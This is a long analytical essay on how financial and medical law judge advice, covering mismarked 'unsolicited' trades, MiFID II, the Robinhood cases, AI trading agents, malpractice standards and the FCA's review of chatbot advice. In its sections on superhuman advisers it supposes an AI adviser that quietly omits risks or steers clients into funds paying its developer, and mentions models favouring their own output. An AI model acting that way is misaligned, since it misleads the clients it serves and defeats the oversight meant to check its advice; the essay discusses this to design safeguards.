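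The term "recommendation" covers more than tips about particular shares. Lee (2021), then an SEC commissioner, pointed out that urging customers to take up day trading is a recommendation even if nobody names a security. According to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest* (2020), a broker who recommends opening a self-directed account must comply with the rule, even if the broker will never recommend anything in that account. If a broker has agreed to monitor an account, checks it and suggests no change, the SEC treats that as a recommendation to hold.

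### Trades marked "unsolicited"

Brokers mark their orders as solicited or unsolicited. Suppose the broker phones the retiree, praises the mining company, takes an order for $50,000 of its shares and marks it "unsolicited". The firm's supervisors now have less reason to check whether the shares suit the retiree. If the price collapses, the record also supports the broker's claim that buying them was the retiree's idea.

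FINRA alleged that a broker at a firm called Fordham wrongly marked more than two dozen trades in one company's shares in the spring of 2008, according to Financial Planning's *Broker to Pay $10K Fine For Allegations of Mislabeling Trades*. Fordham's compliance staff believed the customers had originated the trades, and so did not supervise them properly.

Mismarking can also occur across a whole firm. LeapRate's *Revere Securities Fined $125,000 by FINRA* describes about 19,000 wrongly marked orders for newly issued shares, bonds and property trusts between 2013 and 2023. Revere's representatives had solicited most of these orders, and the fine came to less than $7 per order.

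In a third case, from October 2024, FINRA suspended and fined a senior broker for marking more than 500 share trades as unsolicited when he had recommended them. GRIP's *FINRA disciplinary action update 2024/40* (2024) reports that he had also traded in four customers' accounts without written permission to use his own judgement.

An examiner can establish mismarking from emails and call records without deciding whether any of the trades was wise. Cases are harder when both sides half believe the client had the idea. The law firm Robert D. Mitchell says no clear line separates solicited from unsolicited orders, and suggests asking whether the client traded because of something the broker did. The retiree may not know the answer, particularly if the broker mentioned the mining company in March and the retiree asked for it in May.

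### The European tests

European Union law has an intermediate test between full advice and none. Its main investment directive, known as MiFID II, sets out three levels of protection:

| Service | What the firm must check | If the product fails the check |
|---|---|---|
| Advice or portfolio management | Suitability: the client's knowledge, finances, aims and tolerance for risk | The firm must not recommend it |
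| Sale of a complex product without advice | Appropriateness: whether the client has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks | The firm must warn the client, who can usually buy anyway |
| Execution-only sale of a simple product, such as a listed share, at the client's initiative | Nothing, but the firm must tell the client that it has not checked | Not applicable |

The appropriateness test would identify a retiree who wants to buy a complicated derivative without knowing what it is, but not one who fully understands it and is about to risk rent money on it, because the firm doesn't have to ask about the client's finances.

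The directive treats an execution-only sale as made on the client's initiative unless the client orders in response to a personal communication meant to influence them about a particular product. An advertisement addressed to the general public is not a personal communication. This distinction between personal and general communications is close to the American idea of tailoring.

The directive uses a much stricter version of the same idea for firms outside the EU. A foreign firm can serve a European client without a European licence if the client approaches it "at its own exclusive initiative", an exemption lawyers call reverse solicitation. The firm loses the exemption if it aims even general advertising at people in the EU, or if somebody acting for it promotes its services to them. A client's request for one type of product does not allow the firm to market other types to that client.

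The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, explained its narrow reading in a statement of January 2021, just after Britain left the single market. Some firms had begun asking clients to tick a box agreeing that every trade was their own idea. ESMA did not accept this if the firm had in fact solicited the client. It also warned that clients of an unlicensed firm could lose the protection of EU rules, including compensation if the firm failed. Because a claim that the client acted first can remove so much protection, there is a good case for checking whether it is true.

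American brokers who prompt an order and then mark it as unsolicited are claiming, much like the firms with the tick boxes, that the client acted on their own initiative. European law counts a wider range of people as having prompted the client. ESMA's later guidelines for crypto firms, for instance, cover promotion by paid influencers.

### Massachusetts against Robinhood

Robinhood, an American brokerage known for its phone app, has no brokers who phone customers. In December 2020 the Massachusetts securities regulator, the Secretary of the Commonwealth, accused it of making recommendations through the app. According to *Robinhood Financial LLC vs. Secretary of the Commonwealth* (Wendlandt, 2023), the regulator objected to lists such as "100 Most Popular" and "Top Movers", and to features, including a shower of digital confetti, that encouraged inexperienced customers to keep using the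 app and trade often. Robinhood replied that it was a self-directed broker and made no recommendations.

Robinhood had a financial reason to encourage trading on its app. It charges no commission on shares, but it earns money partly from the firms to which it sends customers' orders, so more trades bring in more revenue.

The Secretary relied on a March 2020 Massachusetts rule, stricter than Regulation Best Interest, that makes brokers fiduciaries when they advise ordinary customers. Brokers must make all reasonably practicable efforts to avoid conflicts of interest, and disclosing a conflict is not enough alone. They must also recommend investments without regard to anyone's interest but the customer's. The rule also covers brokers based elsewhere who serve Massachusetts customers online, according to Brumme (2024), in *SJC Holds Broker-Dealers Serving Massachusetts Customers to a Fiduciary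 Standard*.

Robinhood sued to strike down the rule and won in a lower court, but the state's highest court reversed that decision on 25 August 2023. Robinhood had argued that a ban on "unethical or dishonest" practices could only enforce the industry's existing standards, which had always been lighter for brokers. The judges answered that brokers had abandoned the old model by offering more advice and changing how they earned money, and that the Secretary could respond to the confusion this caused among investors. They also held that the SEC's rule did not prevent a state from adopting a stricter one.

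The judges did not decide whether a list or a burst of confetti is a recommendation. The state's rule, like the federal one, applies only when a broker gives advice or makes a recommendation, so Robinhood could lose its challenge to the rule and still owe its customers nothing under it. In January 2024, Robinhood settled the case and a separate complaint about a data breach for $7.5 million and agreed to change how the app engages customers. No court has since ruled on the features.

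Under NASD's examples, the features would probably not all be classified the same way. "100 Most Popular" resembles a search tool because it shows everyone the same list, based on an objective count. A notification encouraging one customer to buy a particular share would be much closer to a call to action. The confetti names no security and appears after the trade, so it could count as a recommendation only as part of a broader effort to promote frequent trading, the kind of strategy Lee had in mind.

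### Whether prompts change trading

Experiments suggest that app features influence how clients trade, which makes the legal tests more important. The Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian regulator, tested a simulated trading app on about 2,400 people in 2022. Participants who received points for trading made 39% more trades than the others, although the points were worth almost nothing. Those who saw a list of the most traded shares made 14% more trades in those shares. In a similar British experiment, which the FCA published in 2024, notifications increased trading by 11% and prize draws by 12%.

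These were simulations, in which a bad trade costs less than it does in real life. Barber, Huang, Odean and Schwarz studied real trading in *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (2022). They found that Robinhood's customers crowded into attention-grabbing shares more than other small investors did. The shares these customers bought most heavily on a given day returned an average of 4.7% less than expected over the next 20 trading days. The researchers thought Robinhood might attract less experienced investors, which could explain some of the pattern, but they attributed part of it to the app's design.

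Together, the studies suggest that not every order in a self-directed account is the customer's unaided choice. Awarding points for trades had the largest effect, and the list of popular shares had a much smaller one, so a rule that treated the two features alike would be poorly targeted.

An app could lead the retiree to invest in the mining company without recommending it. The company appears on a public list of popular shares every morning for a month. The retiree taps on it and accepts an offer of price alerts. The alerts are accurate, and a large green button makes buying easy. The retiree invests $50,000. Each step looks like something NASD allowed, and the retiree would sincerely say that the investment was their own idea.

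### Orders chosen by the client's AI agent

In 2026 several brokers began accepting orders from AI agents, which are programs that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Public, another brokerage app, began rolling out its version on 31 March, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Robinhood followed on 27 May. Both now let customers connect agents from outside. At Robinhood (2026), it works like this:

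1. The customer opens a separate account and puts money into it.
2. The customer connects an AI agent from another company, which can then see the customer's account data.
3. The customer gives the agent an instruction, such as to build a portfolio of AI or semiconductor companies and keep it up to date.
4. The agent chooses the securities and sends Robinhood the orders.
5. Robinhood executes them and notifies the customer, who can disconnect the agent at any time.

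Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, according to The Information, and over 150,000 by late September. Robinhood states in its terms that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and that the customer bears all the risk of the agents' orders.

SEC staff have considered a version of this arrangement without AI, in which a broker at Firm A recommends a share and the customer buys it through a self-directed account at Firm B. Firm A must comply with Regulation Best Interest, but Firm B does not have to unless it also recommended the share. This makes sense because Firm A is responsible for its advice. If Firm A is replaced by a chatbot whose developer is not a broker, Regulation Best Interest applies to neither company. The agent could put the retiree's $200,000 into Fund B, and the broker would have no duty to mention Fund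 A.

Robinhood's position became harder to defend in late September, when it began offering its own agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Customers choose a model made by OpenAI or Anthropic and give it instructions in plain English. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports Robinhood's view that hosting an agent is not financial advice and that following the agent's suggestions is like asking the internet or a friend.

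That argument is convincing when a customer tells the agent to "Buy $200 of Ford stock", because the agent only enters the order. It is less convincing when a customer tells the agent to look for opportunities overnight, because the customer has then chosen neither the share nor the amount. According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the agent can review the customer's portfolio and trade, and customers approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. A message asking one customer to approve the purchase of a particular share looks very much like a tailored call to action. Turning approvals off may not help Robinhood either, because FINRA treats brokers who trade for customers without informing them as having implicitly recommended the trades. Robinhood sends notifications, but only after the agent has acted.

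Robinhood's best remaining defence is that the agent's suggestions are not its own, because the models belong to other companies and the customer picks one and writes the instructions. But Robinhood chose which models to offer and built the service around them, and NASD's guidance suggests that a disclaimer would not settle the matter.

On 23 June, before the built-in agents appeared, a group of Democrats in Congress led by Foster and Sherman (2026) asked the SEC how it would protect investors who trade this way. They asked what legal responsibilities brokers, developers and the agents themselves have (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026), and requested answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, on the blog elmerdata.ai (2026), reports finding no public reply by 13 August.

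The European warning system has a different weakness. It assumes that the person who places the order will read the warning. An agent could click through it in a fraction of a second, and the client might never learn that the firm thought the product inappropriate. It is also unclear whether the firm should test the knowledge of the superhuman adviser, who would pass any examination about derivatives, or that of the client, who bears the loss and might fail.

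### Where to put the duty

Extending these duties could hurt investors who know what they want and benefit from a broker that simply carries out orders cheaply. Robinhood credits its own model with pushing other brokers to drop their commissions. If brokers had to assess every order, they would have to charge for the work and would probably refuse some trades that customers had good reasons to make. The Massachusetts judges also noted that brokers who merely execute orders should not become insurers of their customers' investments.

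One proposal is to judge the whole course of dealing instead of each message. This needs no new law, since NASD said in 2001 that a series of actions can amount to a recommendation even if no single action does. Regulators could apply that to the month of lists and alerts that led the retiree to the mining company, and an app's logs would give them better evidence than they usually have about phone calls. But it is hard to decide when the duty begins, because a firm has to know whether it owes the duty before the retiree buys, and almost any contact with a customer makes some trade a little more likely.

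Rules about app design avoid that question. A ban on points for trading would apply whether or not a recommendation followed, and an examiner could enforce it by opening the app. Customers would still be free to buy whatever they liked. But the ban would cover only features that regulators have thought of. An agent that talks with its user all day could encourage trading through its tone or its choice of what to mention. The SEC's withdrawn 2023 proposal on predictive technology was meant to cover these broader conflicts, and the members of Congress have urged the agency to return to it.

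The third possibility is to put a duty on whoever supplies the agent. This seems reasonable when the supplier is the broker. Robinhood decides which models to offer and what they can do, so it is well placed to test whether they trade too much or favour certain products, and it profits when they trade. The duty seems harder to justify for an outside agent, because the broker may know nothing about how it works and its developer may not know that anyone is trading with it. Requiring the broker to vet every outside agent would probably end the service, including for customers who wrote their own software and understand it well.

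The choice between "solicited" and "unsolicited" made sense when an idea came from either the broker or the customer. For orders placed by an agent, a modest change would help in both cases. The broker could also record what the customer specified, whether that was the security, the amount, a general strategy, or only a wish to make money. Regulators could then compare the results of trades that customers chose with those that their agents chose, and see whether customers who delegate the most also lose the most.

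## Judging advice when no human expert can check it

Comparing the results of many trades can show whether an adviser does well on average. Courts deciding whether one piece of advice was careless usually ask other professionals instead. A judge who knows no cardiology can hear from cardiologists whether a competent colleague might have done the same. This works only if someone in the profession understands the advice.

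### Custom as the measure of care

English law's usual test for medical negligence comes from the Bolam case of 1957. A psychiatric patient had electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant or restraints, flailed and was seriously injured. Doctors disagreed about those precautions, and the hospital won. Under the test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

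In 1997 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, limited how far doctors could rely on supporting experts. A two-year-old boy with croup had struggled to breathe in hospital, and the doctor responsible did not come when a nurse called. Experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put a tube into his airway. isurv's case summary, *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, quotes the Lords' conclusion that a judge can find a doctor negligent despite supporting experts if their opinion is not shown to be reasonable or responsible. The boy's family lost, and the Lords expected such findings to be made very seldom because judges can't normally weigh medical risks without expert help.

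American judges have been more willing to overrule a whole trade. The Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) concerned tugboats that met a storm off the Atlantic coast in 1928 after missing the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Carrying a radio was not yet an established custom. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) recounts that Judge Learned Hand thought this was no excuse, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. Hand didn't need a sailor's expertise to reach this conclusion, since radios were fairly cheap and anyone could see how a storm warning would help.

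American courts long exempted doctors from this reasoning. In 1974, however, the Supreme Court of Washington held that an eye doctor should have given a patient under 40 a cheap test for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people that young. Critics attacked the decision, and no other court followed it directly. But courts were already deferring less to medical custom, and by 2009 almost half the states judged doctors by whether their care was reasonable, even if it was customary.

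The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law often influence judges, endorsed this change in its restatement of medical malpractice law, approved in May 2024. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, custom now informs the standard but does not determine it. Juries may therefore find that a customary treatment was unreasonable. States can adopt the restatement or ignore it. In *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

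Even the new standard is based on comparison with peers. It defines reasonable care as what is "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" (quoted in epocrates' *Malpractice*, 2025). A superhuman adviser has no similar human peers. Suppose one tells the retiree to put a third of the $200,000 into an investment that no human adviser would have chosen. Expert witnesses could truthfully say that no competent human adviser would recommend it, but that would be true whether the advice was good or bad.

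### What the patient would want to know

Courts depend less on professionals when they decide what an adviser should have disclosed. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit rejected letting doctors set that standard themselves. PolyU's *Canterbury v Spence* explains that the right treatment may seem obvious to a doctor, but the patient has the prerogative to decide where the patient's interests lie. The question became what a reasonable patient would want to know. Jurors can answer that from their own experience, and Hinkle's *Informed Consent and the Family Physician* (1981) warned doctors that patients could now win such cases without expert testimony.

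The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention the risk, because she believed most women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean and that this was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was severely injured by lack of oxygen.

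The judges held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. Whether a risk is material does not depend only on its probability. In an Australian case that the judges followed, the court found that a surgeon should have told a patient who was already blind in one eye about a small risk of blindness in the other.

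The judges gave a good reason for refusing to apply the Bolam test here. Doctors differ in how much they tell patients partly because they differ in how much they respect patients' choices, and medical training doesn't make anyone an authority on that. The judges added that doctors do not meet the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by collecting a signature.

A court could apply this rule to a superhuman adviser more easily than the Bolam test. It could decide that the retiree would have wanted to hear about a one-in-ten chance of losing half the money, without understanding how the adviser estimated that chance. But experts still have to identify the risks, and if only the AI is good enough to see a risk, it could leave that risk out without anyone else noticing.

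Other doctors' opinions also determine which alternative treatments a doctor must tell a patient about. The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others (Appellants) v Forth Valley Health Board (Respondent) (Scotland)* (2023) concerned a man of 39 who died of a cardiac arrest after two stays in hospital with chest pain. His cardiologist had not told him about anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of the inflammation they treat. Some doctors would have prescribed them, but the court held that she had no duty to mention them because a responsible body of medical opinion supported her.

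In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board*, the judges imagined a doctor who reasonably thinks only four of ten possible treatments are suitable. The doctor must explain those four and their risks, but can leave out the other six if responsible colleagues would support ruling them out. In the arguments printed in the Incorporated Council of Law Reporting's report of the case (2024), the family's lawyer warned that under this test information about a treatment "may never reach the patient". The lawyer for the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, had already argued that discussing every option would lengthen consultations and could frighten patients, but accepted that a doctor "has to show her workings".

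A superhuman adviser might consider 10,000 portfolios and show a retiree four. No human colleague could judge whether it was reasonable to discard each of the other 9,996. A record of the discarded portfolios would still be useful, because an inspector could check whether the four it showed were the ones that paid the adviser's developer a commission.

### When following the machine becomes the custom

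A doctor who relies on AI today is judged much like one who relies on a colleague. Froomkin and colleagues explain that relying on it counts as a medical judgement that must meet the standard of a reasonably competent doctor. Accepting a plainly absurd diagnosis could be negligent. A doctor who rejects the AI's advice can usually defend this by showing that other doctors would have done the same.

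Froomkin and colleagues argue that once a machine is measurably better at some kind of diagnosis, courts will come to treat using it as part of ordinary care. A patient whose doctor missed a tumour will point out that the machine would probably have found it. The same thing happened with X-rays. In 1910 a court in Washington state would not treat the failure to take one as proof of negligence, but by 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to make out a case. Diagnostic software could spread faster than X-rays did, since a hospital can send its images to a remote service without buying a costly machine.

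Overruling the software would then become risky. Suppose a doctor and a machine each examine 1,000 patients for a tumour. The doctor is wrong about 100 of them and the machine about 50, including 20 patients whom both get wrong:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 870 | 30 |
| **Doctor wrong** | 80 | 20 |

The human and machine diagnoses differ for 110 patients, and the machine is right about 80 of them. A doctor who always insists on the human diagnosis therefore harms 80 patients to save 30. A hospital's lawyers would tell its doctors to defer to the machine. But the 30 patients whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly could also complain, and Froomkin and colleagues expect some to argue that they belonged to a group that humans diagnose better than the machine does.

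The pressure to defer to the machine could gradually remove the people able to check it. Hospitals will want to save money by having each doctor review more cases, so the reviews will become more superficial. Fewer students will train in a specialty that seems to have no future. New medical records will mostly contain the results of the machine's decisions, which makes it harder to discover that another treatment would have worked better. The law firm ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026) describes a similar prospect in finance, where one person might nominally supervise 10,000 accounts run by AI. Working 2,000 hours a year, that person could spend 12 minutes a year on each account.

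A comment published by Equitable Growth disputes part of this. It argues that the process still needs doctors, because they define the categories of disease and judge afterward whether a diagnosis was correct. This seems right for a tumour that a surgeon can remove and examine, but it is less reassuring for a missed tumour, which may go undetected for years. According to the comment, the greater difficulty lies in the more distant case of a machine that recommends a treatment because similar patients did well on it, and can't explain why.

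Froomkin and colleagues would change the law so that reasonable care requires meaningful participation by a doctor. They admit this would be expensive, since hospitals would pay for both the machine and the doctor. More patients might also die if doctors overrule the machine too often. The stronger argument for requiring a doctor is that medicine needs a supply of independent judgements to test the machines against. Hospitals could get those more cheaply by having doctors diagnose a random sample of patients without seeing the machine's answer.

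### When the experts are wrong

Independent human judgements become less useful as a test when the machine is more accurate than the humans. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. World experts had contributed the problems and their solutions, and a typical problem would take such an expert up to a day. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the problems at an average cost of less than $3 each.

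At first the graders thought the agent had made several more mistakes. When they consulted the experts again, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and the agent's answer was correct each time. The problem the agent did fail required working backward from a curve to its equation and involved some wordplay. Like *TheoPhysEval*, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) points to trouble with answer keys. It reports broken evaluations that came to light when experts regraded the answers.

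Cases in which an expert disagrees with the adviser and the adviser is right should become common. Suppose the expert's answers are wrong 6% of the time and the adviser's 2% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The adviser would be right in about three-quarters of their disagreements. An expert witness's testimony that "I would have advised something different" would then be rather weak evidence that the adviser made a mistake, and perhaps some evidence that the witness did.

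The physicists had trouble producing the right answer, but they could still recognise it by checking the disputed calculation line by line. Chandra and colleagues also point out that such calculations come late in research, after someone has chosen a theory and asked a good question about it. In their experience, current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems. Most advice is more like choosing the theory and the question than doing the calculation.

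### Outcome records

An obvious substitute for peer judgement is to ignore the adviser's reasoning and measure how often the advice proves right. This works well when there are many similar cases and the right answer is soon known. For example, a hospital can compare readings of thousands of scans with what surgeons later found. Even there, the records are often missing. Froomkin and colleagues note that databases rarely link scans to patients' outcomes years later.

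Results can also mislead. One neural network trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as unlikely to die, which implied that doctors could safely treat them at home. The asthma patients in those records had survived because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. Courts can make a similar mistake. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies during labour would halve deaths and brain damage, and it became the standard of care. Later studies undermined those predictions, but patients kept winning malpractice cases.

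For long-term investment, the difficulty is mostly time. Suppose an adviser's portfolios really do beat a cheap index fund by one percentage point a year, and that the difference varies from year to year with a standard deviation of five points. The uncertainty in the average after *n* years is 5 ÷ √*n* points. A common rule of thumb is to take a result seriously when it is twice the uncertainty, which means

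5 ÷ √*n* = 0.5, so *n* = 100 years

Studying 10,000 clients instead of one would not help much if they held similar portfolios over the same years, since one lucky decade would make the advice to all of them look better than it was. The developer would also have replaced the model many times before the record was long enough to be informative.

Outcome records are better at revealing gross incompetence and early harms, such as excessive trading or clients running short of cash, but they are poor at revealing disloyalty. ZwillGen argues that regulators can measure an AI's care against a benchmark but can't easily audit its loyalty from results. Even if an AI adviser had a superb record, earning clients two percentage points a year more than any human, it could still be steering them into funds that cost them half a point and paid its developer.

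### Other AI systems as peers

If human peers are not a good enough benchmark, courts could compare the adviser with other AI systems. "Similar medical providers" might one day include software, and courts could apply a version of the Bolam test by checking whether other respected models would have given the same advice. This would be quick and cheap, and it would catch an adviser that had malfunctioned. It could also expose some conflicts of interest. If five models from companies with no stake in Fund B all recommend Fund A, the developer of a model that recommends Fund B would need to explain why.

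Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models often learn from the same material and fail in the same way. In *TheoPhysEval*, when the agents had no internet access, three of the five made the same mistake on a problem about black holes, measuring lengths where they needed areas. A court that relied on a majority vote of the agents could have ruled against one that got it right. The best agent also solved every problem that any of the others solved, so a panel of the others could not have corrected any of its answers.

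Models may not be impartial judges either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model asked to judge a doctor's decision might mark the doctor down for reasoning differently. Hiding who wrote each answer is a sensible precaution, but it might not remove a preference for familiar reasoning.

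### Opposed arguments before a weaker judge

In court, judges and juries decide questions they couldn't have answered alone, with help from experts and lawyers hired by each side to look for mistakes in the other's case. AI researchers have proposed a similar method, usually called debate, in which two strong systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. The judge doesn't have to understand everything, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's most obvious error.

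Suppose one system tells the retiree to buy Fund B and another argues against it. The second might say that the case for B depends on a fee of 0.2%, when the fund's documents give 1.2%. The retiree can check that in a minute, without being able to evaluate either system's model of the stock market. Debate is most useful when a simple check like this can settle a complicated disagreement. It could work for advice about contracts, insurance policies or medical evidence, where one side can point to a clause or a study that the other has misread.

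Having a second system argue against the first is less useful if the dispute comes down to a forecast. If one system expects high inflation and the other does not, the retiree can judge them only by how convincing they sound. The chatbot in Greubel and colleagues' experiment was about as effective at promoting a bad fund as a good one. An opposing system might have weakened that effect, but it might also have been less persuasive than the chatbot. The Lords saw a similar limit in 1997, when they let judges reject illogical expert opinion but doubted that judges could often recognise it.

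### Machine-checked proof

People can trust a formal proof without trusting its author, because every step must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a fairly simple program checks them one at a time. The AI results that Chandra and colleagues cite include OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published the solution with a formal proof in September 2026. People still have to read the statement being proved and make sure that it says what they wanted to know, but that is much easier than following the argument.

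Some advice contains claims of this kind. Suppose the retiree plans to withdraw $12,000 at the end of each year for 20 years. A computer can prove that $200,000 is enough if the investments earn at least 2% every year after fees, because the withdrawals would then require only about $196,000 at the start. It could also prove that a plan obeys a set of tax rules or never puts more than 62.5% of the money in shares. In medicine, it could verify that dosing software never exceeds a stated limit.

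A 20-year retirement plan is harder to check than a theorem, mainly because some of its assumptions are about the future. A theorem only has to follow from its assumptions, but the plan's assumptions must also be true, and no proof can establish that the investments will earn 2%. Even after the 20 years, nobody will know how a different plan would have turned out, because the retiree will have lived through only one future.

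Different parts of the plan therefore need different checks:

| Claim in the retiree's plan | How someone could check it |
|---|---|
| The fund charges 0.2% a year. | Read the fund's documents. |
| The money will last if returns are at least 2% every year. | Have a computer check a proof. |
| Clients given plans like this rarely sell in a panic. | Compare the records of many clients after a market fall. |
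| The adviser has not overlooked a cheaper way to get the same protection. | Have a rival system look for one and show it to the retiree. |
| Shares will do better than bonds over the next 20 years. | Study past returns, which may be a poor guide. |
| Leaving money to the children matters more than travelling now. | Ask the retiree. |

An adviser could be required to separate its recommendations in this way, so that the client can see how much depends on a forecast nobody can verify. If a plan still looked sensible on the assumption that shares would do no better than bonds, the retiree would not have to trust the adviser's forecast. If the plan depended on shares doing much better, the retiree would need to know that before agreeing, just as Montgomery needed to know about the risk to her baby.

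## Chatbots that advise outside the rules

Splitting a plan into claims that different people can check helps only if someone is required to do it. A regulated British adviser who recommends Fund B must be able to show that it suits the client. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude can recommend the same fund to millions of people, but the FCA does not regulate it as an adviser.

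In July 2026 the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. Mills (2026) found that chatbots increasingly shape how people understand products, how they narrow their options and how they act, in conversations that resemble regulated advice.

### What people expect from a chatbot

The Mills Review included an April 2026 online survey of 5,026 British adults with bank accounts. About one in six of those who managed any of their own finances used AI to help, mostly to explain, summarise or compare things. One in five of these users had uploaded personal data or documents, such as bank statements.

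People were less willing to use AI that took over more of the decision. Thirty-six percent would use AI that assisted them, 30% would use AI that acted with their permission, and 20% would use AI that acted alone within goals they had set. These answers were about imagined products, so they are a weak guide to what people will do once such products are convenient and their friends use them.

Only 26% agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, and 36% disagreed. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 57% agreed. 40% correctly said that they would have no formal route to compensation if a general-purpose chatbot's advice went wrong. The rest either didn't know or believed in protections that do not exist.

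Younger investors seem to have similar misconceptions. In a smaller FCA survey of people aged 18 to 40 who invested or were thinking about it, 44% thought AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% expected compensation if it cost them money, though they would bear the whole loss themselves. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reports that 73% knew AI can be inaccurate, yet 38% were happy to base an investment decision on it alone.

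### How good the advice is

*AI Financial Advice* found that chatbots' general advice on saving and investing is broadly sound. Most people have no professional adviser to compare it with. According to Mills, only 9% of British consumers use traditional advice.

Chatbots have done worse on details that depend on a country's rules. In November 2025 the consumer group Which? put 40 questions about money, law and other consumer matters to six AI tools. One question asked how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance, although the limit for these tax-free British savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the rules. Developers have since replaced those models, and an error like this is easy to correct by looking up the limit.

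The better a chatbot's ordinary answers are, the more its users will rely on it, and the more a fund company would gain by paying to influence a few of its answers.

### Where British regulation stops

British financial regulation covers activities, whoever carries them out. Mills notes that the FCA can regulate a firm for a listed activity whether it is a bank, a technology company "or even a dentist". Anyone who advises people by way of business on the merits of buying a particular investment generally needs the FCA's permission.

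A chatbot can cross that line within a conversation. "Index funds are usually cheaper than managed funds" is general information, but "Sell Fund B and buy Fund A" concerns particular investments. If the retiree has uploaded a pension statement, that recommendation may also be more personal than the targeted support that authorised firms now offer. It is harder to say whether a developer that sells a general-purpose chatbot is in the business of giving investment advice.

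Mills recommended that the FCA examine this within three to six months, which would mean by early January 2027. He wanted it to study how the line between advice and guidance works in conversation, when a general-purpose tool counts as advising by way of business, and how the rules on promoting and arranging investments apply. The FCA could then rewrite its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary, or leave the boundary where it is. He also suggested that, in the longer term, the FCA seek stronger powers under a regime that lets the Treasury bring particular activities under regulation without requiring full authorisation.

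He also warned that developers might start to earn money from referrals, paid placement or "preferential routing" before regulators had caught up. These arrangements closely resemble the ties between car dealers and lenders, and the commissions that Britain banned for investment advisers.

The FCA responded on 19 October in a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA was taking up six of the seven recommendations within its existing work. The FCA still held that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, though tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it. Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) quotes Rusu as wanting "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear. Three days later, another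 FCA official, Sara Woodroffe, confirmed that the regulator would not advocate new legislation on AI (*FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026).

Rusu instead asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" about the limits of their models' financial information and advice, according to *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026). The FCA set no deadline.

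A good disclaimer could correct the mistaken belief that someone will compensate the user. But the retiree would be no better protected, and a statement that the information may be incomplete does not show who pays the developer. Under the test from the car loan cases, a prominent disclaimer could even help the developer avoid a duty of loyalty.

Some critics think the FCA is misreading existing law. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, challenges its position that chatbot users are not receiving regulated advice, and tests it by asking widely available models for specific financial advice. The argument has some force, because the rules depend on what a firm does, and a developer could not normally escape them by calling its product general-purpose. Fatchett acknowledges legal complications. Mills treated the "by way of business" test as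 an open question, so the FCA's confidence seems a little premature.

If the critics are right, developers would have to seek authorisation or stop their chatbots from recommending particular investments. Stopping the recommendations would be cheaper, but a chatbot could then explain index funds and still refuse to compare Funds A and B, a comparison that would save the retiree $89,000. Regulated firms, however, can fairly complain that they pay to check suitability while competing with developers that do not.

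### The American proposal to neutralise conflicts

In July 2023 the SEC voted 3–2 to propose rules for brokers and investment advisers that use software to interact with investors. The proposal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), covered technology that firms use to "optimize for, predict, guide, forecast, or direct" investors' behaviour or results.

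A firm would have had to examine the technology for conflicts of interest, determine whether any put the firm's interests ahead of investors', and eliminate those conflicts or neutralise their effect. For example, if a broker's software ranked funds partly by how much each paid the broker, the broker could have removed the payments from the calculation or changed it so that they no longer affected which fund came first. Telling customers about the payments would not have been enough.

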